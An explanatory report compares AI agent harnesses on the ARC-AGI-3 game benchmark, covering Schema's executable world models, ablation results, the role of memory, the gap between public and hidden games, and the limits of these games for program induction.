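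Zeng and colleagues first reported results in July 2026, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both setups reran weak games. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. Sol replayed its own weak games at a higher reasoning effort. ARC Prize had not verified either score.

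Reruns like these can only raise a score. Applying the rule to the separate results that the team published in September would raise Opus 4.8's score from 86.1% to 96.8%. But the team no longer needed the rule by then, because Fable 5 alone scored 99.2%. It completed all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, 57% of the human total. Counting each action as an example, that is about 390 examples per game, far more than ten, though each game has several rules and the agent spent many of those actions walking to the goal.

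The same models scored 45% to 62% in their makers' ordinary coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, compared with 86% to 99% in Schema. In Claude Code and Codex, they could keep notes and run code but had none of Schema's tools.

Zeng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and having Opus 4.8 play the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score on the ten games |
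|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the recorded history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| A description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check of each step against the prediction | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. On one level, where the player has to fit pieces together while one of them grows, the prose version took 1,219 actions and Schema took 279, because Schema could test arrangements by running the program.

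But the version with an unchecked program did worse than the version with no program. In LS20, for instance, the agent with the unchecked program assumed that refuelling stations never run out and committed to a plan of 43 actions. The station disappeared after the first action, but the agent continued with the plan, went back to the empty station and ran out of energy. An executable model lets an agent commit to long plans, which is a disadvantage when the model is wrong and unchecked.

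The 14-point difference is also less certain than it looks, because the complete Schema's average varied by 12 points between two experiments with the same model and the same ten games. It was 84.8% in the main experiment and 72.9% in the ablation, as the table shows. The ablation limited each game to 2,000 actions, but that probably doesn't explain the lower score, since none of the ten games took more than 956 actions to reach its last completed level in the main experiment.

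### Whether memory does the work instead

Schema's program also serves as memory, since it keeps what the model has learned after the original observations are no longer available to it. Perhaps any good memory would work equally well.

OpenAI's experiment supports this. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, eventually without a record of its earliest moves. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, but did not ask it to write a program. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

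Stronger models gain even more in absolute terms. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapted harness that preserves its reasoning. According to Faisal, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% and 97.5%.

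The most direct test comes from Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models…* (2026). Rodionov had earlier built an agent much like Schema and wanted to know which parts of it were useful. Four versions of a simpler agent, all running in Codex, played the 25 public games once each:

- One had to keep a written description of the game.
- Another also had to maintain a program that simulated it.
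- A third had the program and regular prompts to simplify it, for example by replacing special cases with a shared rule.
- The last had all of this, a fixed format for the program, and tools for replaying the recorded history.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
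| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

The last two rows used an updated version of the agent. Simply requiring a program made little difference with GPT-5.4 at high effort, helped at extra-high effort, and hurt in both tests with GPT-5.5. The version with replay came first every time, though sometimes only narrowly. It used roughly 2 to 3.5 times the resources of the text version. Using a better model nearly always improved results more than using a better way to record the rules.

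With only one playthrough per game, a two-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference. In one game, the replay version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.8, although it had scored 85.9 at the lower effort. That failure alone lowered its average by more than three points.

Rodionov's results also cast doubt on how much of Schema's advantage comes from the program. With Sol at maximum effort, Schema scored 96.7% and Codex alone scored 62.3%. Rodionov's text version, which also ran in Codex with the same model and effort, scored 96.0% on the same games. It added a set of prompts for the agent to keep its account of the rules up to date and to work out what had gone wrong after a failure. An agent can apparently get most of Schema's 34-point gain over Codex alone without maintaining a program.

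That doesn't make code useless, because the text version could still write short scripts. Rodionov tested whether an agent benefits from being required to keep its theory of the game as a program. Memory and programs are also hard to separate because, as ARC Prize noticed, GPT-6 Astra described the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The private notes that the adapted harness preserves may therefore resemble a program.

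Other successful systems also suggest there is more than one way to do this. Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 competition's paper track with a method that keeps a complete history of the game and lets the model search it with code. Strands Agents, a software project that adopted the method, reports that it scored about the same as Schema and a similar harness while using between a fourth and a sixth of the tokens. Zeng and colleagues report, however, that its agents sometimes write simulators without being told to. NVIDIA chose not to build its AVO agent around a program of the game, and Agent Pulse, a newsletter, reports that the agent scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5.

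Memory and code tools alone are not enough, however. An agent called OpenClaw, which had both, scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Earlier models often failed at a more basic level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts and found cases in which a model noticed what an action did but never fitted it into a correct rule for the whole game. Some models also mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew.

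### Public games and hidden games

The scores for Schema, Rodionov's agents and AVO all come from the 25 public games, which ARC Prize intended as an easier demonstration. ARC Prize uses another 55 semi-private games for its own tests and 55 private ones for the competition. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

Designers can also fit a harness to games they have seen, even by accident. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Sol and Fable 5 may also have memorised the public games, since both models came out after them. Their makers give training cut-offs of January and February 2026, shortly before the games launched, which makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

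Schema's tools contain no rules for particular games, and it also did well on DiG-bench, so there is no sign that it depends on game-specific tricks. But it has no score on hidden games. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both on the semi-private set, so there is better evidence that preserving a model's reasoning helps on unfamiliar games than that Schema's program does.

The competition's hidden games are also harder because entries run under tighter limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that competition entries run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, while systems for the public games can call the best commercial models without a time limit. The paper's subtitle, *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*, suggests that scores also depend on how well a system perceives what is on the grid.

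ARC Prize gave three awards halfway through the 2026 competition and reports that only the winner, The Duck by Tufa Labs, played by writing Python. The other two systems showed a model pictures of the game and had it choose an action directly. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt their model and that it did better when it could improvise. They credited their progress to stronger models and the use of images. The Duck threw away its oldest messages to save space, much as the official harness did, so an agent could come first among the small systems without a complete memory.

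In December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed. Frieder scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which, like the one for ARC-AGI-2, uses hidden tasks. Frieder's agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of rules they have confirmed, ideas they have ruled out, and scripts they may reuse. These files remain available when the model's working memory fills up. Because the agents use both notes and scripts, the score doesn't show which matters more.

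### Rules that an agent uses again

The games give an agent many chances to reuse what it learns, because every level after the first builds on earlier ones. The clearest case comes from MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to collect. After about 2,600 actions, Schema's agent found that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it entered another room with an ice maze. By then, the harness had condensed the agent's working memory at least 35 times, but the rule was still in the program. The agent added the new room's layout, left all 58 existing functions and classes unchanged, and found a 38-step route to the gem, on which every step went as predicted.

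Here the program has an advantage over notes. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while the version of Schema that wrote prose had 6,133 lines of notes. In a comparison of single runs, Schema had collected 30 gems at 20,673 actions, while the same model in Codex had collected 23 at a similar cost.

Reuse from one game to another is much weaker. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from storing what they learn as they work through a series of tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, stored knowledge reduced the cost of playing games the agent had seen before by about 13%, but did not reduce it on held-out games. Since the designers tried to make every game new, there may be little to carry over besides general skills the models already have.

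| System | Examples per task | Prepared beforehand | Search cost | Reading or reuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema with Fable 5, public games | About 390 actions per game | Pretrained model; tools for replay, search and checking | Not limited by the score | Program compared with prose; rules reused across levels |
| Rodionov's agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | About 310 to 400 actions per game, where all levels were completed | Pretrained model; prompts, and in one version replay tools | Median of 4 hours 26 minutes per game across the whole study | Program compared with text |
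| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | Pretrained model | About $340 per game with the adapted harness | No |
| Frieder's agents, competition games | Short batches of actions | Pretrained model, compressed; further training on recorded play | Nine hours on one processor for the whole set | Scripts kept for reuse; no comparison without them |

Zeng and colleagues read their agents' programs closely enough to explain individual failures, such as the mistake about refuelling. Nobody tested whether someone who had never seen a game could learn to play it from the program, which would be a natural version of Michie's test.

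### What these games leave out

The games suit program induction very well. People designed them around a few rules, so a short program can always describe them. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the grid shows that result exactly. Schema relies on this when it treats a single wrong prediction as a reason to revise the program.

With noisy observations, that standard would reject correct programs, as it did with mislabelled examples and faulty instruments. Plans would also become less reliable. If each step had a 95% chance of going as predicted, a 38-step route would go entirely to plan only 14% of the time. A system could use probabilities, as PoE-World does, but it would then need many more examples to tell whether a prediction failed by chance or because the rule was wrong.

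An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can also restart a level after a mistake, and the game pauses while the agent chooses its next action. A robot that breaks something cannot restart, and market prices keep changing while a program searches for its next step. Rodionov suggests testing the same versions on AGI Maze, where the player sees only part of the situation. He notes that nobody knows how replaying the whole history would scale to much longer or messier tasks.
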